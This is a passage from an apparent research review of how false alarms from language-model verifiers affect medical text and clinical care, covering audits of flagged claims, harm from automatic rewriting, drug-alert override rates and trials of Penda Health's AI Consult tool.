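Cecil and Freedman recorded their medical experts' opinions before and after the experts read the objections. At first, 65% of the experts' judgments were that there was an error, 22% that there was none, and 12% that more research was needed. Experts who hadn't found an error then answered a second question, in which they had to assume that the earlier reviewers' comments were correct. The share of "error" judgments rose to 85%. Nearly all of the "needs research" judgments changed to "error", as did about a third of the "no error" judgments.

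Almost a quarter of the experts' error verdicts came only after they had read comments they were told to accept. The experts may have learned something true from the comments, but the design can't show whether they did or simply deferred to them. The first question wasn't neutral either, because it mentioned that some reviewers had noticed issues with the text.

The experts also readily found errors in disputed sections that GPT-5 had not flagged. They found errors in 173 of these 242 sections (71%), compared with 90% of those it had flagged. Human readers had flagged most of the 242, so many probably did contain errors. The fact-checkers, who had to look for evidence, found errors in 48% of the unflagged sections and 87% of the flagged ones. Their verdicts support GPT-5's flags more strongly than the experts' do because the difference between the two groups is larger.

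Pairs of medical experts agreed on 81% of the 114 sections that two of them judged. This is barely more than chance, because they said "error" 89% of the time, and two people who did so at random would agree on 80%. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.05. This sample gives little reason to trust one expert's verdict on a disputed section.

The definition of an error also widened between the two stages. The first readers' instructions excluded verifying references, while the medical experts' instructions listed nonexistent publications as an example of a minor error. Some of the errors the first readers missed were therefore outside their task.

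Cecil and Freedman found similar problems in MedExpert, an existing set of labelled chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Experts upheld 51 of 65 flags that GPT-5 had raised on sections labelled correct. One upheld flag concerned how normal it is to bleed after amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the fetus, and another whether the test uses stirrups. The experts also reviewed 59 sections that MedExpert's annotators had marked as wrong and GPT-5 had passed, and they rejected the annotators' verdict on 27. The annotators had both missed errors and marked correct sections as wrong, so correcting only the missed errors would have skewed the results.

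### What a fair audit needs

Reviewers should first judge a text without knowing whether a verifier flagged it or why. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*. They audited MedCalc-Bench, a test of calculating medical scores from patient notes, whose answer key GPT-4 had helped produce. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate the answers, picked 50 cases with large disagreements, and asked physicians to work out each score without seeing either answer. The physicians' scores matched the original key in 10 cases and the recalculated one in 37. At least on cases chosen because the two keys disagreed, then, physicians working blind usually agreed with the recalculated answer.

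Blinding works poorly if reviewers see only flagged texts, because they will expect errors. An audit should therefore include texts that the verifier passed, which are also needed to estimate how many errors it missed. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of ways to evaluate medical tests without a perfect standard, explains that rechecking only the disagreements is "typically not recommended" because it gives biased estimates.

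Checking only the flagged texts inflates a verifier's apparent recall. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 texts labelled correct contain hidden errors, and a verifier flags 100 of the 1,000 at random. About five of the flagged texts will contain hidden errors. If reviewers check only those 100 texts, they will find no other errors, so the verifier's recall on the 1,000 texts will appear to be 100% when it is about 10%. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) recommend also retesting at least some cases in which the two methods agreed. Goodman and colleagues left their published accuracy figures uncorrected because of this bias. Hoelzle and colleagues did update their labels, which raised the model's F1 for detecting patients with a recurrence from inpatient progress reports from 73% to 85%.

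Reisle and colleagues checked unflagged entries as well as flagged ones, just as the cardiology guideline study checked accepted claims. In a random sample of 90 database entries, they found errors in 4 of the 14 flagged entries and 3 of the 76 unflagged ones. The flags therefore caught 4 of the 7 errors (57% recall), and 73 of the 83 correct entries were left unflagged (88% specificity). An error was about seven times as likely in a flagged entry as in an unflagged one, so the flags were informative even though most were false alarms. But with only seven errors in the sample, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 90%. When errors are rare, an audit has to cover hundreds of unflagged texts to estimate recall much more precisely.

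An audit also needs a category for claims that qualified people dispute or can't judge. The experts who labelled Reisle and colleagues' test data agreed 78% of the time, and 88% of their disagreements were over whether there was enough information to decide. Ye and colleagues let physicians answer that a score couldn't be calculated, but only one physician reviewed each case, so the study couldn't measure disagreement between physicians. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (2026) used four blinded physicians, who were unanimous in 85% of cases, and a fifth who broke ties. Breaking a tie produces a usable label but hides the disagreement. Auditors could instead calculate the false-alarm rate twice, counting disputed claims first as correct and then as errors, and publish both figures.

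## What happens when software rewrites text that was wrongly flagged?

A clinician who sees a false alarm can dismiss it, but some software acts on flags without showing them to anyone. In August 2025, Abridge, which makes software that drafts clinical notes, described how its system corrects unsupported claims in real time, before the clinician reads the note. If the verifier in such a system flags a correct claim, the rewrite may replace it with a wrong one, and the clinician won't know that the first draft was right.

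*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* provides the most detailed measurements of this problem. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid checked by hand every claim that their verifier flagged on its first pass, then traced what rewriting did to each one.

### From first answer to corrected answer

Masimov and colleagues prepared 160 questions about four guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology. In 100 of them, the question describes a patient from a published case report. The others ask for facts, such as the threshold for a diagnosis. Each question went through five steps:

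1. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answers from memory in six or seven sentences. Its prompt forbids hedging.
2. GPT-4.1-mini, a much smaller and cheaper OpenAI model, splits the answer into claims. It sets aside claims about the individual patient, because a guideline can't confirm them.
3. A search finds the five guideline passages most similar to each remaining claim.
4. GPT-4.1-mini reads the passages and labels the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable. Only "refuted" counts as a flag.
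5. GPT-5.4 rewrites the answer to fix the refuted claims. The new answer then goes back to step 2, for up to three rewrites, unless the verifier has nothing left to refute.

For each rewrite, GPT-5.4 receives the refuted claims and the verifier's one-sentence reason for each, with an instruction to fix those problems and keep everything else. The published description of this prompt doesn't mention the guideline passages, so the stronger model seems to act on the weaker model's objections without having the evidence for them.

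The researchers repeated the process three times with each of four search methods, for a total of 1,920 runs. All four methods used the same first answers, so one claim could be flagged several times.

### What the 606 flags turned out to be

The verifier flagged 606 claims on its first reading. Many were repeats of the same claim, and grouping them left 160 distinct claims.

| Class | What it means | Flags | Distinct claims |
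|---|---|---|---|
| True hallucination | The claim contradicts the guideline | 284 | 59 |
| Verifier error | The claim agrees with the guideline | 235 | 75 |
| Correct by another source | The guideline text doesn't directly contradict the claim, and another source supports it | 50 | 18 |
| Other guideline version | The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 8 |

The share of false alarms depends on which classes of claim count as correct. It is 39% if only the verifier errors count, 47% after adding the claims that another source supports, and 53% after also adding the claims from other guideline versions. The 47% figure is probably the most useful for a clinic. It includes the 50 claims supported elsewhere, which the verifier should have labelled "unverifiable" because it was told to refute a claim only if a passage clearly contradicted it. ItEXCLUDES the claims from other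 guideline versions, since a clinician would want to know that a claim came from an outdated guideline.

The verifier looks worse when repeated flags on the same claim are counted once. True hallucinations account for 47% of all flags but only 37% of the distinct claims flagged, because the verifier flagged each hallucination about five times on average and each wrongly flagged claim about three times.

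About half of the flags were wrong despite a low false-alarm rate because errors were rare, as in finished radiology reports. The verifier accepted 14,274 claims, and if these also come from the first reading, it flagged only about 2% of the correct claims.

The labels are less certain for verifier errors than for true hallucinations. A practising internist, one of the study's three authors, reviewed all 62 distinct claims that were candidates for true hallucinations and reclassified three of them. The study describes no similar clinical review of the verifier errors, so some of the statements counted as wrongly flagged may really be wrong.

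Some of the flags counted as verifier errors may have been correct. Masimov and colleagues had a second judge, GPT-5.4, assess all 606 flagged claims using the same prompt and passages as the first. It refuted 234 of the 284 claims counted as true hallucinations, but also 113 of the 235 counted as verifier errors. If all 113 were in fact false, the share of correct flags would rise from 47% to 66%.

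The two models may instead have made the same mistakes, since they come from the same company and were given the same passages. But GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, and *Verification Mirage* found that models tend to be lenient about their own errors, so GPT-5.4's objections are somewhat more credible. Masimov and colleagues list the 113 cases as needing another look.

### What rewriting did to correct claims

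Correction harm occurs when a rewrite prompted by a flag makes a correct claim wrong. The table compares what happened to the real errors and to the claims the verifier refuted by mistake.

| Outcome | 59 true hallucinations | 75 verifier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after rewriting | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 |
| Correction harm | 4 | 15 |
| Unchanged despite the flag | 1 | 12 |
| Still disputed at the limit of three rewrites | 6 | 8 |
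| Different outcomes in different runs | 2 | 5 |

When GPT-5.4 rewrote the claims that the verifier had wrongly refuted, one in five became wrong. The verifier had flagged these claims as needing a correction that the guideline didn't support, and GPT-5.4 made one.

Rewriting weakened another 17 claims until the verifier stopped flagging them. It also weakened 11 of the 18 claims that another source supported. Masimov and colleagues consider this safe, although the answer loses content. It may not always be safe in a guideline, where the strength of a recommendation is part of its meaning. In 14 of the 59 true hallucinations, the original error was a recommendation with the wrong strength or logic, such as "is recommended" for a treatment that "should be considered".

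The verifier was still refuting eight claims when the process reached its limit, so a person reading the final flags would have had to work out that the claims were correct.

Most of the remaining wrongly refuted claims stayed correct. GPT-5.4 reworded 18 of them and left 12 unchanged, despite instructions to fix them. A better verifier would have prevented some of the harm, but probably not all. Correction harm followed 44 of the original 606 flags, and the second judge would have raised only 24 of those 44.

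### Errors in the final answers

After all the rewriting, the final answers still contained 76 claims that the verifier refuted:

| Origin of the refuted claim | Number |
|---|---|
| An original error that rewriting hadn't fixed | 26 |
| An error that rewriting had introduced | 17 |
| A claim from another guideline version | 3 |
| Another new error | 3 |
| A claim that had never been wrong | 27 |

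The first four rows add up to 49 genuine errors, 35% of which were introduced by correction. More than a third of all refuted claims were correct.

Even so, rewriting removed most of the errors that the verifier found. The number fell by about 83%, from 284 on the first reading to 49 in the final answers. Those 49 errors were in 32 answers, 1.7% of the total. Masimov and colleagues describe the improvement as roughly tenfold, but that figure compares 284 claims with 32 answers. Comparing claims with claims gives an improvement of about sixfold.

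The 1.7% figure also leaves out errors that the verifier had accepted. The study estimates that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 6.7%. This estimate is based on 100 claims that the internist reviewed without seeing any model's verdict, drawn from a sample of 300 that GPT-5.4 had already judged a second time. The internist reviewed all 11 claims that GPT-5.4 disputed and found 3 wrong, then reviewed 89 of the other 289 and found 2 wrong. The estimate weights the two groups by their size.

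The five errors were small distortions of the guidelines. One answer gave a blood-pressure target that excluded exactly 130 mmHg, which the guideline allows. Each run had about seven accepted claims, so if 3.2% of accepted claims are wrong and the errors are independent, about one answer in five contains an error that the verifier missed. Given the interval for the error rate, this share could be from 5% to 40%.

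By the study's projection, the verifier accepted about 452 wrong claims. If rewriting left these unchanged, the process removed 235 of about 740 errors, or roughly a third. Given the uncertainty in the 3.2%, the true share could be from about a fifth to three-fifths. That is a useful improvement, but much smaller than the change in flagged errors suggests.

The count of 17 errors introduced by correction may be too low for the same reason. If GPT-5.4 changed a correct claim into a wrong one and the verifier accepted the new version, the error wouldn't be among the 76.

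In the study, a single run caught 36% to 41% of the 59 known errors, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. These recall figures exclude errors in questions that were never flagged. Each run also seems to have started with a new answer, so some of the errors it "missed" may not have been in that answer.

### When rewriting fixes more than it breaks

Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, gives a simple rule for deciding whether to act on a verifier's flags. Let π be the verifier's precision, R the share of flagged errors that rewriting repairs, and D the share of wrongly flagged correct items that it makes wrong. For N flags, the change in the number of correct items is

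N × [πR − (1 − π)D]

Rewriting therefore does more good than harm if precision is above D / (R + D). This rule gives one repair and one new error equal weight.

For the cardiology claims, rewriting repaired 38 of 59 true hallucinations (R = 64%) and spoiled 15 of 75 claims that the verifier had wrongly refuted (D = 20%). At these rates, rewriting repairs more claims than it spoils only if the verifier's precision, the share of refuted claims that are true hallucinations, exceeds 24%. Here it was 44% (59 of 134).

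The margin nearly disappears if weakening a correct claim counts as damage. D is then 43%, and the required precision rises to 40%. If the 11 weakened claims that another source supported are also included, damage outnumbers fixes, with 43 correct claims spoiled or weakened and 38 errors fixed. Counting this way is pessimistic, because a vague claim usually does less harm than a false one.

High precision isn't enough if the model doing the rewriting is poor. Hegde tested Llama 2 7B, an old and weak model, on school mathematics. Of the 540 answers the detector flagged, 473 were wrong, a precision of 87.6%. When the model tried those questions again, it corrected only 58 of the 473 wrong answers and spoiled 50 of the 67 correct ones. The net gain was eight correct answers out of 1,319 questions. Even a much better detector would have been limited by how rarely the model could repair its own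 errors.

Rewriting can also do less good when most of the original text is right. Chanhnourack (2026), in *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, added a verifier to a system that answered questions about a user's past conversations and was already right about 95% of the time. Adding it fixed 3 wrong answers but spoiled 11 of 58 correct ones, so Chanhnourack rejected it. At that rate, the verifier would have spoiled about 90 of the system's roughly 475 correct answers.

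Correction can work much better than this. *BiVerify* (2026) describes a method that checks mathematical answers by working both forward and backward. It corrected 261 wrong answers and made only 22 correct ones wrong.

The best medical comparison is *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, a cancer study by Vladika, Domres and colleagues that the cardiology researchers took as their model. Its system also splits answers into claims, checks them against guidelines and rewrites the ones it rejects. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised recall from 44% to 78% but lowered precision from 95% to 61%. The cancer researchers chose this version, which flagged more claims, because they expected the rewriting step to dismiss false alarms.

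With GPT-4o doing every step, that expectation mostly held:

| Questions | Precision | False alarms that rewriting made false | Answers improved | Answers worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | 66% | 0% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 100% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Real cases from a hospital tumor board | 85% | 17% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 86% | 0% | 7.7% | 3% |

The 17% is probably one claim out of six, which is too few to show that tumor-board cases are especially risky. Almost none of the flags in the second row were false, so rewriting could damage few correct statements.

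Other models did worse on the prostate cancer questions. Rewriting made 30% of the wrongly flagged claims false with Gemma 3 27B, 44% with MedGemma 27B and 50% with Llama 3 70B. These percentages also rest on few claims, because each model wrongly flagged only 2% or 3% of all claims. MedGemma still improved 30% of answers and worsened 6%, the best overall result on this set.

Rewriting can also do damage for reasons other than wrong flags. OpenBioLLM 70B had a precision of 88%, and none of its false alarms led to a false claim, but it worsened 10% of answers and improved only 4%. Vladika and colleagues suggest that answers can get worse when the search finds less relevant passages or the correction adds a hallucination.

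GPT-4o's lower rate of correction harm may come partly from better information during rewriting. The cancer system retrieved new guideline passages for each claim and used them in the rewrite, while the cardiology system seems to have passed only the verifier's reason to the rewriting step. The two studies also used different verifiers and standards for judging claims, so we can't tell from them how much the difference in information mattered.

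### Counting hallucinations with an unreliable verifier

False alarms also distort research on how often models hallucinate. According to Masimov and colleagues, most published evaluations of systems that check and rewrite claims treat the verifier's verdicts as correct. The cardiology study would then have reported 606 detected hallucinations, about twice the 284 that the audit confirmed. Even if the second judge was right about all 113 disputed claims, that count would be about 50% too high.

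However, the verifier's count of 606 may not overestimate the total number of errors. Adding the projected 452 missed errors to the 284 confirmed ones gives about 740. The false alarms partly offset the missed errors in the count, but nobody could have known this without checking both flagged and accepted claims. The projection is also very uncertain, with a range of about 380 to 1,250 total errors.

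Wrongly flagged claims can distort comparisons between models, even when the same verifier checks every model. Suppose one model makes 10 errors in 1,000 claims and another makes 40. A verifier that catches 80% of errors and flags 3% of correct claims would flag about 38 claims from the first model and 61 from the second. The second model would appear to make only 1.6 times as many errors as the first, when it actually makes four times as many.

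Some researchers require more than one model to agree before they count a claim as an error. *PanCanBench* (2026), a test of answers about pancreatic cancer, counts a claim as wrong only if both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reject it. This requirement should remove some false alarms, although the 113 disputed cardiology claims would have counted as errors under a similar rule.

The benefit of correction is also hard to measure if the same verifier scores the text before and after rewriting, because every claim it stops flagging looks like a success. In the cardiology study, the verifier refuted no claims in 96% to 99% of final answers, depending on the search method. In some of these answers, the verifier stopped flagging a correct claim because GPT-5.4 had weakened it.

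## What do false alarms cost clinicians and patients?

Every false alarm takes time to read. A clinician who believes one may change a correct decision for the worse, and the patient may get tests or treatment they don't need. Dismissing a false alarm does little other harm at the time, but the clinician may get used to dismissing warnings and later dismiss a valid one.

Researchers have measured longer visits, changed decisions and extra tests after advice from language models, but only a few experiments separate the effects of wrong advice from those of right advice. False alarms from a language model may also lead clinicians to ignore its valid warnings, but this is still an inference from older alert systems.

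### Alerts that almost every doctor overrides

Many hospitals have used automatic drug warnings for decades. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software checks the order against the patient's recorded allergies and other medicines, and shows a pop-up alert if it finds a conflict. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert. Savage, Wang and Shieh (2023), in *A Large Language Model Screening Tool to Target Patients*, cite a 2006 review for the usual estimate that doctors override or ignore 49% to 96% of alerts. The more recent *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts.

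An override doesn't prove that the alert was false. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug-interaction alerts from primary care practices linked to two Harvard hospitals, which had already screened out many unimportant warnings. Clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts. Reviewers then looked at 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 68% appropriate. The other 158, or 32%, exposed patients to dangers such as sharp falls in blood pressure. That share may be lower among clinicians who override alerts less often.

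*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) provides better evidence of false alarms. In 2023, a large hospital in Alabama generated 101,492 drug-allergy alerts, about 11 for each patient who had any, and doctors overrode 98.9% of them. Fewer than 10% of the alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had received the drug before, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues presume that most of these patients tolerated the drug, which would make the warnings unnecessary.

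Doctors overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when no earlier use was recorded. They overrode 98.5% when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening and 98.9% when it wasn't. If doctors had been weighing each alert, these rates should have differed more. Physicians at the hospital told Masud and colleagues informally that they often anticipate false alerts and pick a meaningless reason to dismiss them. But the nearly identical rates could also mean that almost all the alerts were useless, including those about serious reactions.

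Ignoring a valid alert can be dangerous. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review, reports that the odds of harm from a drug were 6.14 times as high after inappropriate overrides as after appropriate ones. Some difference is expected, because reviewers call an override inappropriate when they think the alert was right about the danger. The result doesn't show that earlier false alarms caused doctors to ignore valid alerts. Testing that would require comparing doctors who see many false alarms with similar doctors who see few.

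### Flags that come with reasons

Drug alerts are repetitive, so a doctor who has seen the same warning about the same drug ten times can dismiss it at a glance. A language model's flag usually concerns something specific in one patient's record and comes with a written explanation, so it takes longer to read, and clinicians may take longer to learn to ignore it.

A verifier's explanation could make a false alarm less or more harmful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* points out that reasons can help physicians check a suggestion, and a clinician may spot a bad argument sooner than a bad verdict. But fluent, confident writing could also make a wrong flag more convincing. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

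Most tests of verifiers can't measure what false alarms cost because no clinician acts on the flags. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of language models that evaluate medical text, warns that retrospective studies may miss alert fatigue and automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking it. It suggests first running such systems in "silent mode", on real cases but without showing clinicians the output. Researchers can then count how many alerts would appear, but they can only learn how clinicians respond by showing them the alerts, as Penda Health did in its Nairobi clinics.

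### AI Consult as an on-request tool

Penda introduced the first version of AI Consult in February 2024. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. During a visit, clinicians could press a button and choose what they wanted a language model to comment on. Korom and colleagues say clinicians used the tool in about 60% of visits, but *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports 21.7% of 258,106 visits between February and October 2024. Use rose from 4% to 47% over those months, so the 60% may describe a later period.

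A tool that runs only on request rarely interrupts anyone, but it can't help clinicians who don't realise they have made a mistake. The adoption study concluded that overconfident clinicians would underuse such a tool.

The first version also gave some bad advice. Penda's own team reviewed 100 visits and found no unsafe output. In a later study, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%). At that rate, the chance of finding none in Penda's sample would have been about 1 in 3,000, so the two reviews must have used different standards or covered different advice.

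Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of the 1,469 visits, but 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations appeared in the final record. Some of the 67 may not have replaced a correct decision, because the clinician may already have planned the same thing. In 118 visits, a risk in the clinician's first notes was gone from the final record. If removing one risk offsets one harmful recommendation in the final record, the tool did more good than harm, but by less than two to one.

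### The redesign

The second version, launched in January 2025, ran automatically and returned the green, yellow and red results described earlier. Penda's team made several changes after watching clinicians use it. An early design had only red pop-ups, so it couldn't raise lesser concerns without interrupting clinicians. It also showed nothing when the model had no objection, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. The team added a green checkmark to show clinicians they could continue.

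One software fault produced a cycle of false alarms. If a red alert about an earlier step appeared while a clinician was typing, acknowledging the alert made the model check the unfinished section. The model could then flag that section as incomplete, which produced another red alert. The engineers fixed this by changing the software so that acknowledging an alert no longer triggered a check.

The team set the thresholds by writing definitions and examples into the model's prompt. For instance, missing vital signs always called for a red alert. During the first month of use, the team also stopped the model from requesting tests that the clinics couldn't perform. Korom and colleagues report that when the threshold was too low, the excess alerts were immediately obvious.

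Even after this work, clinicians at first did little about the alerts. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits were "left in red", meaning that the model's last result in at least one category was still red. This was true both for clinicians who could see the alerts and for colleagues for whom the tool ran silently. False alarms may not have been the main cause of this apparent alert fatigue. Penda's reviewers thought the red alerts were generally good, and the system was slow, so feedback often arrived too late to be useful.

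Penda sped up the software, coached clinicians, and sent each of them their own left-in-red rate with a ranking against their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. However, clinicians can clear a red result either by fixing a real error or by complying with a false alarm, so ranking them on this rate rewards both.

### Fewer errors and longer visits

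The 2025 study covered 39,849 visits from January 30 to April 18. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, had access to the tool. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits. The table gives the reduction in errors from March onward, after the first month of adjustments. It also gives the share of visits with an error according to the tool's final color, including results that clinicians without the tool never saw.

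| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors with the tool | Errors when final result was red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 32% | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 10% | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 13% | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The reductions are relative. In absolute terms, the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14.

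The colors were informative about history, diagnosis and treatment, but not about tests. When the final result for diagnosis was red, the physicians saw no clinically meaningful error in 54% of those visits. For treatment, the figure was 32%. Some of these red results were probably false alarms, but the percentages aren't false-alarm rates, because the physicians rated the visit rather than the alert, and their agreement on whether a visit contained an error was only modestly better than chance.

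The median visit took clinicians 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. At 1,000 visits a day, an extra 3.4 minutes each would add up to about 57 hours of clinicians' time. The gap was widest in visits where the model ran most often, which suggests that clinicians spent the extra time responding to it. Some of that time went into correcting real errors, and the study doesn't separate it from time lost to false alarms.

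All 36 clinicians who answered a survey, out of 57 with access to the tool, thought it improved their care, but some complained of alert fatigue. One described getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep any medicine down. Clinicians rated about an eighth of the model's responses, and gave a thumbs down to 13% of the rated responses in the first two weeks and 4% to 7% later. The ratings also cover green results, so they don't measure the share of alerts that were false.

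Penda's safety reports included no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. In three cases, heeding its alerts might have prevented or reduced harm. In one of these, an infant with low oxygen levels died after the tool had produced several red alerts. At the time, the alerts didn't always appear on screen, so nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

The lower error rates may overstate the improvement in care. The physicians judged only what clinicians had written down, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. Penda and OpenAI staff carried out the study, and OpenAI paid for it.

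### What happened to patients in the randomized trial

In a trial published in *Nature Medicine*, Agweyu and colleagues measured whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult, which still ran on GPT-4o. They randomized 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients from April to July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or unsuitable prescription.

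Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favors the tool, although the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with it. Adjustment can reverse the direction because the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. For example, the Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients with the tool but only 9% of those without it.

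The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit. There was no sign that AI Consult harmed patients overall, but the result combines the effects of its good and bad advice, so the benefit of valid alarms could hide harm from false ones.

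Here are the full ratings behind the expert panel's 92% approval of 1,000 pieces of red-alert advice:

| Panel's rating of the advice | Number |
|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. This 23% rejection rate is far below the 90% or more that is common for drug alerts. The panel considered clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 716 cases. Since only 82 pieces of advice fell short of "mostly safe and appropriate", at least 634 of those decisions concerned advice that the panel considered sound.

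The panel saw clinicians neglect good advice much more often than they followed bad advice. Earlier false alarms may have contributed to this neglect, but they seem unlikely to be the main reason because there were so few bad red alerts. Clinicians may have lacked time, disagreed with the panel, or found some of the advice sound but too minor to act on. If they followed the 42 unsafe or inappropriate pieces of advice as often as the rest, they would have followed about 8 fully and 24 partly.

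The added time was also shorter than in the earlier study. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, and the estimated difference was at most a minute. The two studies measured time differently and included different visits, so the earlier study's extra 3.4 minutes may not be typical even at Penda.

### Correct judgments that clinicians abandoned

The experiment most similar to a study of verifier false alarms used ordinary drug alerts. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 medical students to prescribe for nine invented patients. In three cases the software gave correct alerts, in three it gave none, and in three it warned against a safe drug while failing to warn about a dangerous one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to check them against a drug reference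 linked from the alert.

With the false alarm, students left out the safe drug in 64% of cases, compared with 7% when there were no alerts. They also prescribed the dangerous drug in 78% of cases, compared with 49%. The false alarm always coincided with a missing alert, so the second increase may have come from the missing alert, the distraction of the false alarm, or both.

These students followed most false alarms, while the doctors in Alabama overrode almost every alert. The students were less experienced, but they also had reason to trust the software and hadn't seen thousands of useless warnings. If trust explains much of the difference, a more accurate verifier will raise fewer false alarms, but each one will be more likely to change a decision.

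Specialists also give up correct judgments. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the AI in moving their estimate across a 25% threshold. The change was right 29 times and wrong 38 times. The study reports a 7% rate of harmful changes, but this is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The rate must be higher among experts who were right and then saw wrong advice.

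Experts abandoned a correct judgment equally often with and without time pressure, 19 times in 280 assessments in each condition.

Clinicians can be much less accurate when an AI's suggestions are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians were right about 63% of a set of cases on their own, but only 53% after seeing inaccurate AI predictions for them.

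*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

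Physicians given error-free advice scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. This is an average over all six cases, so the drop in the three cases where the advice contained errors could be about 28 points. No group worked without AI, so some of the gap may come from losing the help of good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice.

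No clinician in these experiments faced a language model's false objection to a correct decision they had already made. The results make it very likely that some clinicians would give in to one, but they don't show how many.

### Tests and treatment that patients didn't need

A false automated finding can lead to unnecessary treatment. *Black Box Warning*, a review of language models in infectious disease consultations, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had misread as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, and 10% of all cases led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

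The best evidence on language models comes from *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study of two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers changed their prescribing for more than half of patients after getting feedback from a language model, but physicians at the clinics saw little or no improvement in diagnosis or treatment. Yet academic physicians who later reviewed some of the notes preferred the plans made with the model's help. This disagreement adds to the doubt about measuring AI Consult's benefits from written records.

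The feedback also led to fewer negative malaria tests, but more negative tests for urinary tract infection and anemia. Abaluck and colleagues found no significant increase in the detection of any of these conditions. Extra tests that don't detect more disease are to be expected if some of the model's concerns were false alarms, although a negative test can still be worth doing.

The randomized trial at Penda found no sign of overtreatment in the areas it examined. Patients were about equally likely to get appropriate antibiotics with or without the tool, and spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with it. Rates of diabetes testing among patients at risk were also similar. These results don't rule out unnecessary tests for other conditions.

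A false alarm could also affect a patient's care long after the visit if it introduces a wrong diagnosis into the record. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tested part of this process by adding unsupported diagnoses to patient records and having a language model, Gemma-4-26B, summarize the records. A clinician reviewed 24 cases and judged 14 of the added diagnoses truly unjustified. Seven of these reached the summaries, and the clinician thought five would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. These effects are one clinician's prediction, since no patient's care depended on the summaries.

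## How should false alarms be weighed against missed errors?

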